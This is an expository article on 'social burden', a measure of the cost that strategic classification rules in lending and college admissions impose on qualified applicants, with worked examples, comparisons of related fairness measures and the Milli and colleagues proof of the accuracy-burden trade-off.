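# Social burden as a measure of harm to wrongly rejected applicants in admissions and lending simulations

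## Decision rules, qualified applicants and strategic responses

Social burden is the average cost that qualified applicants, meaning those an institution would want to accept, would have to incur to be accepted under a given decision rule. It belongs to the study of automated decisions in lending, hiring and college admissions, where an institution scores each application and accepts applicants whose scores are high enough. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed the measure in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, in response to research that had looked only at how well such rules served the institution.

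### Scores, thresholds and errors

When a college admits students or a bank makes loans, it cannot observe whether the student would graduate or the borrower would repay. It instead combines features it can observe, such as test results, grades, outstanding debts and the number of open accounts, into a score. A higher score goes with a higher chance of the outcome the institution wants. FICO, the credit score most familiar to American borrowers, works this way. In the sample of 301,536 scores that Milli and colleagues used, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the chance of repayment rises with the score across the whole range. A single number is a cruder summary of a student. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) use a "college preparedness" score as one of their examples in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, but concede that it may not hold enough information about an applicant.

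The decision rule accepts applicants who score at or above a threshold, τ, and rejects the rest. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on the rescaled FICO scale for a prime-rate loan. A bank that cares only about profit sets its threshold at the break-even point, where the expected gain from lending equals the expected loss. If a repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default loses it 4, that point is a repayment chance of 80 percent, because 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, restate the known result that the break-even point depends on the losses from each kind of error and not on how many applicants have each score. A college that weighed both kinds of error equally would break even at 50 percent.

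A qualified applicant is one who would produce the wanted outcome, whatever their score, such as a student who would graduate or a borrower who would repay. The papers write this as Y = 1, with Y = 0 for the unqualified, and often call qualified applicants "positive individuals". The FICO sample uses a convention to assign these labels. Anyone who fell 90 days or more behind on at least one account within the next 18 to 24 months counts as having defaulted, and everyone else counts as having repaid.

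Since a score gives only the odds of repayment, almost any threshold produces two kinds of error. The bank can wrongly reject someone who would have repaid (a false negative) or lend to someone who defaults (a false positive). Suppose 1,000 people apply and 800 of them would repay. The bank accepts 700, of whom 640 repay and 60 default. Before anyone adapts to the rule, the bank has wrongly rejected 160 qualified applicants. Its true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants it accepts, is 640 out of 800, or 80 percent. A higher threshold would reduce defaults but increase wrongful rejections.

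The bank finds out about the 60 but not the 160, because a person without a loan has no chance to repay one. Srinivasan (2020) makes the same point about test data from past lending in *ML-fairness-gym*, a Google Research post on simulating such decisions. Such data may contain no information about applicants whom the lender refused. The builder of a simulation gets around this problem by assuming a chance of repayment for every score, so the count of wrongful rejections is only as accurate as those assumptions.

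### Why applicants adapt

Once applicants know or guess which features go into the score, those with the means start changing those features to raise it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of the number of books in a household, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If a college used this number for admissions, families would soon buy books they had no intention of reading. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good one when people have reason to aim at it.

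The example of books is stylized, but Milli and colleagues note that creditworthy Americans routinely open a certain number of credit lines within a certain period to raise their scores. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) describes a similar response in admissions, where a heavy weight on the SAT leads students who can afford it to take preparation courses and retake the exam.

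*Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* (Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, 2019) found that 54 percent of nearly 14 million students from the high school classes of 2006 to 2014 took the SAT more than once. Each sitting cost roughly $40 to $60 and required some hours of study and testing, though low-income students who obtained a waiver could take the test twice for free. Retaking once raised students' combined best section scores, which many colleges use, by about 90 points on a scale that went up to 2400. It also raised the chance of enrolling at a four-year college by 13 percentage points, though this estimate comes from students whose first score fell just short of a round number, and they may have been unusually keen. Low-income students were 21 percentage points less likely to retake than high-income ones. The test lost some of its weight while colleges made it optional, but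 elite universities have been bringing the requirement back, according to The EDU Ledger's *Why Top Colleges Are Reversing Course on Test-Optional Admissions* (2026).

It is unclear whether a higher score after test preparation or retaking reflects a better student. Hu and colleagues treat test preparation as spending that raises the score without changing academic readiness. Goodman and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the gains from retaking to familiarity with the test or to actual learning. Like Hu and colleagues, Milli and colleagues assume in their model that adaptation changes an applicant's features but not Y.

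### The strategic classification game

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features in response to the rule. In the standard model, the institution publishes its rule, and then each applicant either leaves their features alone or changes them at a cost. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The applicant's payoff is 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection, minus the adaptation cost. The value of acceptance serves as the unit, so a cost of 0.3 means 30 percent of what acceptance is worth to the applicant.

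The applicant's best response follows from this. An applicant already above the threshold does nothing. An applicant below it makes the lowest-cost change that would reach the threshold if that cost is no more than 1, and otherwise changes nothing and remains rejected. No applicant makes a larger change than is needed to reach the threshold, since going past it brings no extra benefit.

The institution can anticipate how applicants will respond. Suppose a college scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those who would graduate are exactly those who would score 60 or more without preparation. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and each additional point costs 0.05 in fees, tutoring and time, so applicants will prepare to gain up to 20 points. If no one adapted, a threshold of 60 would sort them perfectly. But everyone who starts at 40 or above can reach 60, so the college also admits students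 who will drop out. If it publishes a threshold of 80 instead, only applicants who start at 60 or above get in, and the college again admits exactly those who would graduate. (An applicant who starts at exactly 60 incurs a cost of exactly 1, and Milli and colleagues assume that such an applicant adapts.) However, qualified applicants who start below 80 are worse off, because they would have been admitted without preparation under the lower threshold.

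In this example, the number of errors depends on when the college counts them. Before applicants adapt, a threshold of 80 wrongly rejects every qualified applicant who starts below 80, but after they adapt, it wrongly rejects nobody.

All this assumes that the college knows what a point costs applicants, and that applicants know the rule and respond to it optimally. Milli and colleagues themselves doubt the assumption about applicants. They mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations, which suggests that people learn a rule gradually and from one another.

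### What the common fairness measures leave out

Researchers have mostly tested whether a rule treats two groups of applicants alike by comparing some form of acceptance rate. Demographic parity requires the institution to accept the same share of each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity, which requires the institution to accept the same share of the qualified applicants in each group, so that the true positive rates match. Hardt, Price and Srebro objected to demographic parity partly because a bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched.

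Hardt, Price and Srebro describe both measures as "oblivious" because an auditor can compute them from the group, decision and outcome for each applicant, without looking at the features or at how the score was produced. This helps when the formula behind a score is secret, as it often is. However, it also means that neither measure can account for what applicants must spend to reach the threshold, since that depends on how far their features lie from it and on what it takes to change them.

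Suppose the bank has 100 qualified applicants in each of two groups and, before adaptation, accepts 80 from each. Equal opportunity holds exactly, even if the 20 wrongly rejected applicants in the first group are each two points short of the threshold and the 20 in the second group are each thirty points short. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) state in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* that equal true positive rates do not guarantee that qualified people in different groups face similar burdens. Such a gap is realistic if Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, are right that disadvantaged groups typically start further from the threshold.

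Valdrighi and colleagues write the two measures as costs to the applicant, which shows the same omission in another way. Demographic parity assigns the same fixed cost to every rejection. Their version of equal opportunity assigns that cost only to wrongful rejections. An applicant who misses by one point bears the same cost as one who misses by forty, and acceptance carries no cost, no matter what the applicant spent to get it. At the college with the threshold of 80, after adaptation, the cost of wrongful rejection would be zero for everyone, including the student who spent nearly the whole value of a place on tutoring.

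### Decisions that change the next applicants

So far the college and the bank have each decided once, but real applicants come back, and the first decision may have changed them. A repeated decision simulation models this loop on a computer. For the bank, each turn roughly follows Srinivasan's description of Google's ML-fairness-gym. The program draws an applicant, and the bank compares the applicant's score with its threshold. If the bank lends, the program randomly determines whether the borrower repays, using the probability of repayment at that score. The borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. The borrower then returns to the pool, so the program draws the next applicant from a slightly different population.

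Liu and colleagues analyzed one step of this loop mathematically. The expected change in a borrower's score is the gain from repaying times the chance of repayment, minus the loss from defaulting times the chance of default. In a hypothetical case where repaying adds 5 points and defaulting subtracts 15, a borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying gains 1 point on average (4 minus 3), and one with a 70 percent chance loses 1 point (3.5 minus 4.5). A bank that lowers its threshold for a disadvantaged group can therefore lower that group's average score. Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the average, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the model's parameters.

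In the model of Liu and colleagues, rejected applicants keep, on average, the score they had, so the harm of a denied loan, including a wrongly denied one, appears only indirectly, as a widening gap between a group that gets many loans and a group that gets few. Liu and colleagues point out that a small change to the model would let rejection harm applicants directly.

In the simulated bank, scores change after the decision because of the loan's effect on the borrower. In a simulated college, scores usually also change before the decision, because applicants look at the current threshold and prepare. The college sees only the prepared scores, later learns who graduated, and then sets a threshold for the next class. In both simulations, the results depend on the applicant responses and score changes that the programmer specified. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a framework for simulating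 the long-term fairness of lending and other systems, lists the fidelity of the simulated environment as a limit on the validity of its results.

### From the institution's accuracy to the applicant's cost

Researchers modelled classification as a Stackelberg game before they applied the idea to students and borrowers. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) traces the approach to 2011 work by Brückner and Scheffer, which was motivated by spam filtering. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues then gave the subject its name in a 2016 conference paper. In their game, Jury publishes a decision rule and Contestant responds by changing its features. Contestant's payoff is the outcome minus the cost of getting it. Jury's payoff is accuracy alone, the probability that the decision on the changed features agrees with the truth about the original ones. They showed how to find a nearly optimal rule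 efficiently when costs have a simple form, in which each state of the features has a value and the cost of moving between two states is roughly the difference between their values. They also proved that the problem is computationally hard for costs in general. Their experiments used spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and few people mind if a filter puts a burden on spammers.

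The model had therefore always included the applicant's cost, but only to predict what applicants would do. Milli and colleagues, who again included Moritz Hardt, called this approach "institution-centric". Their paper, which circulated in 2018 and was published in January 2019, kept the game and proposed reporting the cost to qualified applicants alongside the institution's accuracy. Hu and colleagues independently raised a similar concern at the same conference. They tracked the welfare of applicants from two groups with different costs, and they allowed some features to be harder to change than others. For example, a student can raise an SAT score but cannot change last year's grades.

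Later work has applied social burden outside the original game. Barrainkua and colleagues apply it to recourse, the changes a rejected person could make to reverse a decision. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) plots it against accuracy in experiments on real data and finds that models with similar accuracy can impose very different burdens, although the burdens vary less among the most accurate models.

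## What social burden counts

Milli and colleagues build social burden from a cost for each applicant, which they call the individual burden.

### The cheapest way in

Write x for the features an applicant starts with, x′ for features the applicant could have instead, and c(x, x′) for the adaptation cost of moving from x to x′. The individual burden is the lowest of these costs among all the x′ that would get the applicant accepted:

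b(x) = min c(x, x′), over all x′ that the rule accepts

If the rule already accepts the applicant, b is zero, because the applicant doesn't need to change anything. In their work on FICO scores, Milli and colleagues assume that each point an applicant must gain adds the same amount, α, to the burden. A rejected applicant's individual burden is then α times the number of points the applicant still needs.

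A borrower with several features usually has more than one way to get accepted, and social burden counts only the one with the lowest cost. Suppose a borrower could get accepted either by paying off a credit card, at a cost of 0.3, or by opening two new accounts, at a cost of 0.5. The borrower's individual burden is 0.3, even if they don't know about the first option and take the second.

The minimum also depends on which changes the analyst treats as possible. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) describes a tool that searches for the smallest change that would reverse a model's decision. For one person whom the model considered at risk of diabetes, that change was an infeasible drop in body mass index from 35.3 to 10.1. When restricted to realistic values, the tool instead proposed lowering the person's glucose from 115 to 71, a larger change by the paper's measure of distance.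 Ruling out changes can raise an individual burden but never lower it.

In Milli and colleagues' model, every change to an applicant's features has a finite cost, but real rules may use features that nobody can change, such as age. If even one qualified applicant had no way to get accepted, that applicant's burden would be infinite, and so would the average. Anyone who calculates social burden from real features therefore has to decide how to treat such applicants.

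### The average over qualified applicants

Social burden is the average individual burden among applicants with Y = 1:

B = E[b(x) | Y = 1]

Here E stands for the average, and the condition after the bar restricts it to qualified applicants. B therefore averages over all qualified applicants, including those the institution accepts as they are, who each have a burden of zero.

B also includes costs that applicants never incur. Milli and colleagues state that it covers what qualified applicants would need to spend to be accepted, whether or not spending it would be in their interest. An applicant who would need to spend 1.5 to get a place worth 1 will spend nothing, but still adds 1.5 to the total.

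A simulation can calculate social burden without labelling each applicant as qualified or not, because it already assigns a chance of success to each score. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 60 has 300 applicants: 100 score 50 and have a 40 percent chance of repaying, 100 score 58 and have an 80 percent chance, and 100 score 70 and have a 90 percent chance. On average, 40, 80 and 90 applicants in these groups are qualified, or 210 in total. If raising a score by one point costs 0.05, the burden per applicant is 0.5, 0.1 and 0 respectively. The total burden on qualified applicants is 40 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1 = 28, and dividing by 210 gives a social burden of about 0.13.

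### Ten qualified applicants

In this example, a college uses a score that predicts graduation imperfectly, so some students who would graduate score badly. Ten qualified applicants score 75, 70, 65, 62, 60, 56, 52, 48, 36 and 30. As in the earlier college example, raising a score by one point costs 0.05 and a place is worth 1, so no one will prepare to gain more than 20 points.

With a threshold of 60, the college accepts the first five as they stand. The other five are 4, 8, 12, 24 and 30 points short, so their individual burdens are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.5. These add up to 3.9, and dividing by all ten qualified applicants gives B = 0.39.

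Applicants actually spend much less. Those who score 56, 52 and 48 prepare and get in, at a combined cost of 1.2, or 0.12 per qualified applicant. Those who score 36 and 30 don't prepare, because getting in would cost them more than a place is worth, and they stay rejected. The college wrongly rejects half of the qualified applicants before they adapt and 20 percent afterward. The two applicants who spend nothing account for 2.7 of the total burden of 3.9.

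The same ten applicants fare as follows under higher thresholds. The last row caps each individual burden at 1, for reasons explained below.

| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 70 | Threshold 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections before adaptation | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Social burden, B | 0.39 | 0.755 | 2.23 |
| Mean spending | 0.12 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Wrongful rejections after adaptation | 20% | 30% | 100% |
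| Mean loss, with each cost capped at 1 | 0.32 | 0.575 | 1 |

At a threshold of 100, even the strongest applicant is 25 points short and would have to pay 1.25 to reach it. Nobody prepares, so spending drops to zero while the college turns away every qualified applicant. This rule is easily the worst of the three by social burden, although an auditor who looked only at what applicants spent on tutoring and test fees would conclude that it was the least costly.

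### Wrongful rejections, weighted by the cost of reversing them

Since applicants who are accepted as they stand contribute nothing, B is the product of two factors:

B = (share of qualified applicants rejected as they stand) × (their mean cost of reversal)

The first factor is 1 minus the true positive rate before adaptation. In the example, a threshold of 60 gives 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39, and a threshold of 70 gives 0.8 × 0.944 = 0.755. Barrainkua and colleagues define social burden as this product. They prove that it follows from the plain average by splitting qualified applicants into accepted and rejected, dropping the accepted because their cost is zero, and rescaling the remaining sum by the share who were rejected.

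Social burden counts every wrongful rejection that the rule would make before anyone adapts, and weights each one by the burden of undoing it. A qualified student who is one point short adds 0.05 to the college's total, and one who is thirty points short adds 1.5. The weight does not depend on whether the applicant is still rejected at the end. At a threshold of 60, the students who score 56, 52 and 48 all get in eventually, but they still account for 1.2 of the total of 3.9.

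Because B is a product, different situations can produce the same value. Suppose the threshold is 60 and all ten qualified applicants score 52.2. Each is 7.8 points short and has a burden of 0.39, so B is 0.39 again. All ten prepare, and after adaptation the college wrongly rejects nobody. Now suppose eight of the ten score above 60 and the other two score 21. Each of those two is 39 points short and has a burden of 1.95, so B is still 0.39. Nobody prepares, and after adaptation the college wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. Publishing the two factors alongside B would distinguish these cases.

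The two definitions differ in which change they measure. Milli and colleagues use the change that would get an applicant accepted with the least effort, while Barrainkua and colleagues use the change that a recourse algorithm recommends. The two burdens are equal only if the algorithm finds a change that takes the least effort. Barrainkua and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference matters a great deal. They trained a neural network on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then ran three recourse algorithms on it. In the racial group with the highest burden, the three algorithms gave social burdens of 1.28, 4.56 and 6.25. The network and its true positive rates were the same each time, so the difference came from the recommended changes.

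If the recommended changes all work, each is at least as large as the smallest change that would work, so a figure calculated from them can overstate the burden in Milli and colleagues' sense but cannot understate it. The highest group burden under this network was therefore at most 1.28, and the other two figures reflect the algorithms more than the network. (These are distances between feature values, so they are not comparable with the college's 0.39.) But the recommended change may be the only one a rejected person knows of, in which case the higher figures are closer to the burden that person actually faces.

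### Social utility

Milli and colleagues considered another measure, social utility, which is the average value that qualified applicants end up with if they respond optimally. It has a simple relationship to the individual burden. There are three cases:

- If b is 0, the applicant gets the place for free and ends up with 1.
- If b is above 0 but no more than 1, the applicant pays b, gets the place and ends up with 1 − b.
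- If b is above 1, the applicant does not adapt, stays rejected and ends up with 0.

All three are covered by the expression 1 − min(b, 1), where min(b, 1) is the smaller of b and 1. Averaging over qualified applicants gives

social utility = 1 − E[min(b, 1) | Y = 1]

The average on the right is the capped loss in the last row of the table, which is what qualified applicants lose compared with a rule that accepts all of them as they are. Social utility at the college is therefore 0.68 at a threshold of 60, 0.425 at 70 and 0 at 100. The direct calculation gives the same answer. At a threshold of 60, for example, 80 percent of the qualified applicants get a place and the average applicant has spent 0.12, which leaves 0.68.

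The capped loss is the sum of two quantities that an institution could in principle observe: mean spending and the share of qualified applicants who stay rejected. It is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32 at 60 and 0.275 + 0.30 = 0.575 at 70. Social burden (B) exceeds the capped loss by the amount that the burdens of these rejected applicants exceed 1, averaged over all qualified applicants. At 60, the burdens of 1.2 and 1.5 exceed 1 by 0.7 in total, or 0.07 per qualified applicant, so B is 0.39 while the capped loss is 0.32. If no qualified applicant stays rejected, B equals the capped loss and social utility is 1 − B.

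### Why Milli and colleagues prefer burden

Milli and colleagues chose social burden because it "makes fewer assumptions about individual behavior". Measuring social utility requires assuming that applicants respond optimally, which they doubt. Some applicants who could profitably prepare will not, and others will spend money on preparation that does not get them in. This does not affect the individual burden, which depends only on the rule, the applicant's starting features and the cost of changing them.

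*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) replaces the standard assumption with simulated populations of 100,000 in which some people respond to a noisy impression of the rule and some do not respond at all. Social burden can still be computed for these populations because, at any given threshold, it is the same whether everybody adapts or nobody does. It falls as the share of people who do not respond grows, because the institution's best threshold falls.

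This argument has difficulty with applicants for whom reaching the threshold would cost more than a place is worth. At a threshold of 60, the college applicant who scores 36 has an individual burden of 1.2, and the one who scores 30 has a burden of 1.5. Neither incurs any cost, but each loses a place, which is worth 1. Social burden instead counts the cost of getting a place, so it makes the second applicant's situation look 25 percent worse than the first's when both have lost the same thing. At a threshold of 100, B implies an average cost of more than two places per applicant, although each applicant has lost exactly one.

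B equals applicants' actual mean loss only if they all pay whatever acceptance costs, even 1.5 for a place worth 1. At a threshold of 60, that loss is 0.39. It would be 0.5 if nobody adapted, because five applicants would each lose a place, and 0.32 if everybody responded optimally. B can therefore be calculated without knowing how applicants behave, but reading it as the harm they suffer assumes behavior that is less plausible than optimal response.

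The capped loss, however, is meaningful even if applicants do not respond optimally. An accepted applicant loses at least b, and a rejected one loses at least the place, which is worth 1. Each applicant therefore loses at least min(b, 1) whatever they do, and the average of these amounts is the smallest average loss the rule can cause qualified applicants. Social utility is correspondingly the best they can achieve, though Milli and colleagues are right that they may achieve less.

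Social burden still has the practical advantage of requiring less information. The ten applicants are 7.8 points short of 60 on average, so B is 7.8 times the cost of a point, whatever a place is worth. To cap the costs, an analyst also has to know how many points' worth of effort a place would justify, which probably varies between applicants. The uncapped figure also reflects how far out of reach acceptance is. The capped loss is 1 for both the applicant who scores 36 and the one who scores 30, but the first would need a grant of 0.2 to make preparation worthwhile and the second would need 0.5.

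Some descriptions of social burden blur the difference between a cost applicants would face and one they actually incur. Barrainkua and colleagues, for example, describe it as the expected cost "incurred" by wrongly rejected people. But at the college with the threshold of 60, qualified applicants incur 0.12 on average, less than a third of the social burden.

### Other measures called "burden"

Several fairness papers use "burden" to mean something else. Sharma and colleagues define a group's burden as the average distance between its members and their counterfactuals. A counterfactual is an invented applicant who resembles the real one as closely as possible but gets the opposite decision. When Sharma and colleagues compared racial groups in the Adult data, they included everyone who received an unfavorable decision from the model, qualified or not. They found higher burdens for Black people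 and people recorded as "Other" than for the remaining groups. Their model was 99.2 percent accurate on test data, so nearly everyone in the comparison must have been correctly rejected and would be excluded from a measure of social burden.

Van Rosmalen, van der Steen and colleagues (2022), in *Bursting the Burden Bubble?*, tested CERTIFAI's measure against demographic parity, and on one of their datasets it gives a different result from social burden. They invented 80 applicants in two equal groups, with half of each group qualified, and trained a model that classified all 80 correctly. The model accepted 50 percent of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. Rejected applicants were on average 11.6 units from their counterfactuals in one group and 4.65 in the other. Van Rosmalen and colleagues take this difference as evidence of unfairness that demographic parity had missed. Social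 burden is zero for both groups because the model rejected no qualified applicants.

CERTIFAI's measure also differs in that it averages over rejected people only, so it doesn't reflect how many there are. This can make a stricter rule look more lenient. If the college raises its threshold from 60 to 61, the applicant who scores 60 joins the rejected with a burden of only 0.05. The mean burden among the rejected qualified applicants falls from 0.78 to 0.70, even though each of them now faces a higher burden than before. Social burden, by contrast, rises from 0.39 to 0.42.

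The same issue affects van Rosmalen and colleagues' result on real data. In a sample of 1,000 credit card customers from Taiwan, their model gave a favorable prediction to 96.7 percent of women and 94.8 percent of men. CERTIFAI's burden was 1.38 for women and 0.94 for men, which they interpreted as a disadvantage for women. But the model rejected a smaller share of women, and multiplying each burden by the group's rejection rate reverses the order, giving about 0.046 for women and 0.049 for men. Both results are uncertain because the model rejected only around 40 people in total, and van Rosmalen and colleagues warn that the difference they found may be a measurement error.

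Barrainkua and colleagues use a measure called expected recourse cost, which multiplies the mean cost among rejected people, including the unqualified, by the share of the group that was rejected. In their census experiment, one recourse algorithm gave a social burden of 4.56, and the highest expected recourse cost of any racial group under the same algorithm was about 116.

Kuratomi, Pitoura and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Burden of (Un)fairness Using Counterfactuals*, propose a measure closer to social burden. It covers only wrongly rejected people and combines the rate of wrongful rejection with the distance to the counterfactual. *CounterFair* (Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calls the measure accuracy weighted burden and restates it as the total distance for wrongly rejected people in a group divided by the number of qualified people in that group. This is equivalent to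 Barrainkua and colleagues' definition with distance in place of cost. The 2022 paper's version, normalized accuracy weighted burden, also divides by the number of features, as Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Explaining Unfairness*. Adding features that no applicant needs to change would therefore lower the normalized measure without making acceptance easier.

Other authors choose which applicants to count according to their purpose. *FACEGroup* (2024), a method for auditing groups, counts everyone rejected when assessing demographic parity and only the wrongly rejected when assessing unequal error rates. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) uses "burden" to mean the average cost itself, as Barrainkua and colleagues note in a footnote on the conflicting terms.

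To see how far these definitions diverge, suppose that five unqualified applicants with scores of 50, 45, 40, 30 and 20 also apply to the college with the threshold of 60. Their costs of reversal are 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2. If distance is measured by the same costs, the college has all of the following burdens at once:

| Measure | Who is in the average | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Social burden (Milli and colleagues) | All qualified applicants | 0.39 |
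| Accuracy weighted burden (*CounterFair*) | All qualified applicants | 0.39 |
| Mean cost of wrongful rejections | Qualified applicants rejected as they stand | 0.78 |
| Burden (Sharma and colleagues) | Everyone rejected as they stand | 0.965 |
| Expected recourse cost (Barrainkua and colleagues) | Everyone who applies | 0.643 |

The units also differ in practice. CERTIFAI's distance for tabular data combines scaled differences in numerical features with a count of mismatched categories, and *CounterFair* combines the size of the changes with the number of features changed. Neither measures burden as a fraction of the value of acceptance. Readers can't tell from a distance of 1.38 whether a rejected borrower could qualify for a loan with a month of effort or would need more effort than the loan is worth. Converting these burdens into a capped loss therefore requires first estimating how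 burdensome the changes are relative to the value of acceptance.

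## Why a stricter rule raises the burden

Raising a threshold cannot make it easier for anyone to be accepted, so social burden either rises or stays the same. An institution may still want a higher threshold for the sake of accuracy. Milli and colleagues prove that when applicants adapt, the most accurate threshold is at or above the one the institution would choose if they did not, and that any accuracy it gains by moving there comes with a higher social burden.

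### What the proof assumes

Write l for the chance of success that goes with an applicant's features before anyone adapts, such as a borrower's chance of repaying. In this section, the threshold τ is a value of l rather than a score. The institution cares about accuracy after adaptation. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so if nobody adapted, the best threshold would be 0.5, which Milli and colleagues call τ₀. (For a bank that breaks even at a repayment chance of 80 percent, the same argument works with 0.8 in place of 0.5.)

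The proof assumes that the institution expects optimal responses and that adapting does not change whether an applicant is qualified. If adapting did make people better borrowers or students, some of the burden might be worth imposing. The proof also assumes that costs are "outcome monotonic", which means that only moves to features with a higher l cost anything, and that these moves cost more when the starting l is lower or the final l is higher.

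Together, these conditions mean that the cost of a change depends only on l before and after it. For example, if paying off a credit card and opening two accounts led to the same l, outcome monotonicity would require them to cost the same. This is a strong assumption, because real applicants can probably find some changes that raise their apparent chance of success at unusually low cost.

### Every rule works like a threshold

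The first step of the proof reduces every rule to a threshold. For any rule, let τ be the lowest l among the features it accepts. Applicants who start below τ have no reason to aim higher than τ, and all features with that l cost them the same. Applicants who start above τ but whom the rule rejects can switch to accepted features at τ for free, because τ is lower than their own l. The rule therefore ends up accepting the same people, at the same cost to each, as a threshold at τ.

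Under these assumptions, an institution can't escape the trade-off by designing a cleverer rule. Its only real choice is where to put τ.

### The proof

The rest of the argument follows what happens as the institution raises τ:

1. A higher target costs at least as much from any starting point, so no individual burden falls. Social burden is an average of individual burdens, so it doesn't fall either.
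2. Fewer applicants get in after adapting, and those with the lowest l drop out first.
3. Losing an applicant with l below 0.5 improves accuracy on average, and losing one with l above 0.5 reduces it. At a threshold of 0.5, the institution accepts everyone with l of at least 0.5, plus weaker applicants who adapt. Raising the threshold further removes these weaker applicants, so accuracy rises until applicants with l of exactly 0.5 can only just afford to adapt. This is the most accurate threshold, τ*. Beyond it, the institution loses applicants who would more likely than not succeed, and accuracy falls.
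4. If two thresholds give different accuracy, the higher one must shut out some applicants whom the lower one lets in. Milli and colleagues assume that every applicant has some chance of success, so some of those shut out are qualified. Their burdens are higher under the higher threshold, and so is the average.

So any threshold more accurate than τ₀ also has a higher social burden. The same trade-off holds for social utility, which falls as the threshold rises.

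Milli and colleagues summarize the result in their abstract as "any increase in institutional utility necessarily leads to a corresponding increase in social burden". This holds only up to τ*. An institution whose threshold is above τ* can increase accuracy and reduce social burden by lowering it.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank's applicants have values of l spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reaching the threshold τ costs an applicant 4(τ − l) and acceptance is worth 1, so applicants will make up a shortfall of at most 0.25. The bank therefore accepts everyone whose l is at least τ − 0.25.

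Qualified applicants are more common at higher values of l. Their density at l is 2l, so social burden is

B = ∫ 4(τ − l) · 2l dl, from l = 0 to τ, which equals 4τ³/3

To find accuracy, write a for τ − 0.25, the lowest l that gets in. The bank is right about a rejected applicant with probability 1 − l and about an accepted one with probability l. Adding these up over the whole population gives

accuracy = 0.5 + a − a²

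This is highest when a is 0.5, so τ* is 0.75. The share of qualified applicants who stay rejected is a².

| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.625 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after adaptation | 0.6875 | 0.734 | 0.75 | 0.6875 |
| Social burden, B | 0.167 | 0.326 | 0.5625 | 1.333 |
| Wrongful rejections before adaptation | 25% | 39.1% | 56.25% | 100% |
| Wrongful rejections after adaptation | 6.25% | 14.1% | 25% | 56.25% |

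If the bank raises its threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of unqualified applicants it accepts falls from 56.25 to 25 percent, so its accuracy rises by 6.25 percentage points. But social burden more than triples, and final wrongful rejections rise from 6.25 to 25 percent of qualified applicants. For these rejected applicants, reaching the threshold would cost more than acceptance is worth. A threshold of 1 is no more accurate than a threshold of 0.5, but its burden is eight times as high.

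The last gains in accuracy add the most burden per point. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 adds 2.25 points of accuracy and 0.055 of burden. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.75 adds 0.25 points of accuracy and 0.105 of burden, which is about 17 times as much burden per point. A similar pattern occurs whenever accuracy levels off smoothly near its peak, because burden keeps rising there.

### Thresholds between the extremes

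Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a threshold between τ₀ and τ*. One of their examples is an aid organization that uses machine learning to decide where to send help after a disaster. The qualified applicants, people who need aid, may find it very hard to change their features, which is a reason to avoid a high threshold. But aid that goes to people who game the system is no longer available to others, which is a reason not to ignore adaptation altogether. Another reason to stay below τ* is that applicants learn a rule gradually. An institution could start at τ₀ and raise its threshold as they learn.

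They also compare two kinds of equilibrium. The Stackelberg solution is τ*, the best threshold for an institution that commits in advance. In a Nash equilibrium, neither the institution nor the applicants can do better by changing only their own choice. For the institution, this means that no other threshold would sort applicants more accurately, given the features they have after adapting.

In the worked example, everyone who adapts ends up at exactly τ, so the bank can't tell these applicants apart. They started between τ − 0.25 and τ, and their average chance of repaying is τ − 0.125. The bank will keep accepting them if this average is at least 0.5, which requires τ to be at least 0.625. If τ is above 0.75, some applicants with l above 0.5 are too far below the threshold to adapt, so they keep their original features. The bank can see that they are worth accepting, so it would lower its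 threshold. The Nash equilibria are therefore all the thresholds from 0.625 to 0.75.

Milli and colleagues prove that if costs are continuous and every value of l occurs in the population, the Nash equilibria form an interval ending at τ*. A Nash equilibrium can therefore have a lower burden than the Stackelberg solution but never a higher one. At a threshold of 0.625, the burden on applicants is 42 percent lower than at 0.75, and the bank's accuracy is only 1.6 points lower. Still, a bank that can commit to a threshold and cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer 0.625.

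Whether an institution can commit may depend on how often it updates its rule. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show that if the institution updates much faster than applicants adapt, the applicants in effect move first. They cite ride-sharing drivers who log off together to trigger surge pricing, then log back on once fares have risen. For logistic regression, a common prediction method, Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides prefer the outcome in which applicants lead. This doesn't directly show that social burden would be lower, because the applicants in their model want the highest possible predicted outcome rather than just one that passes a threshold.

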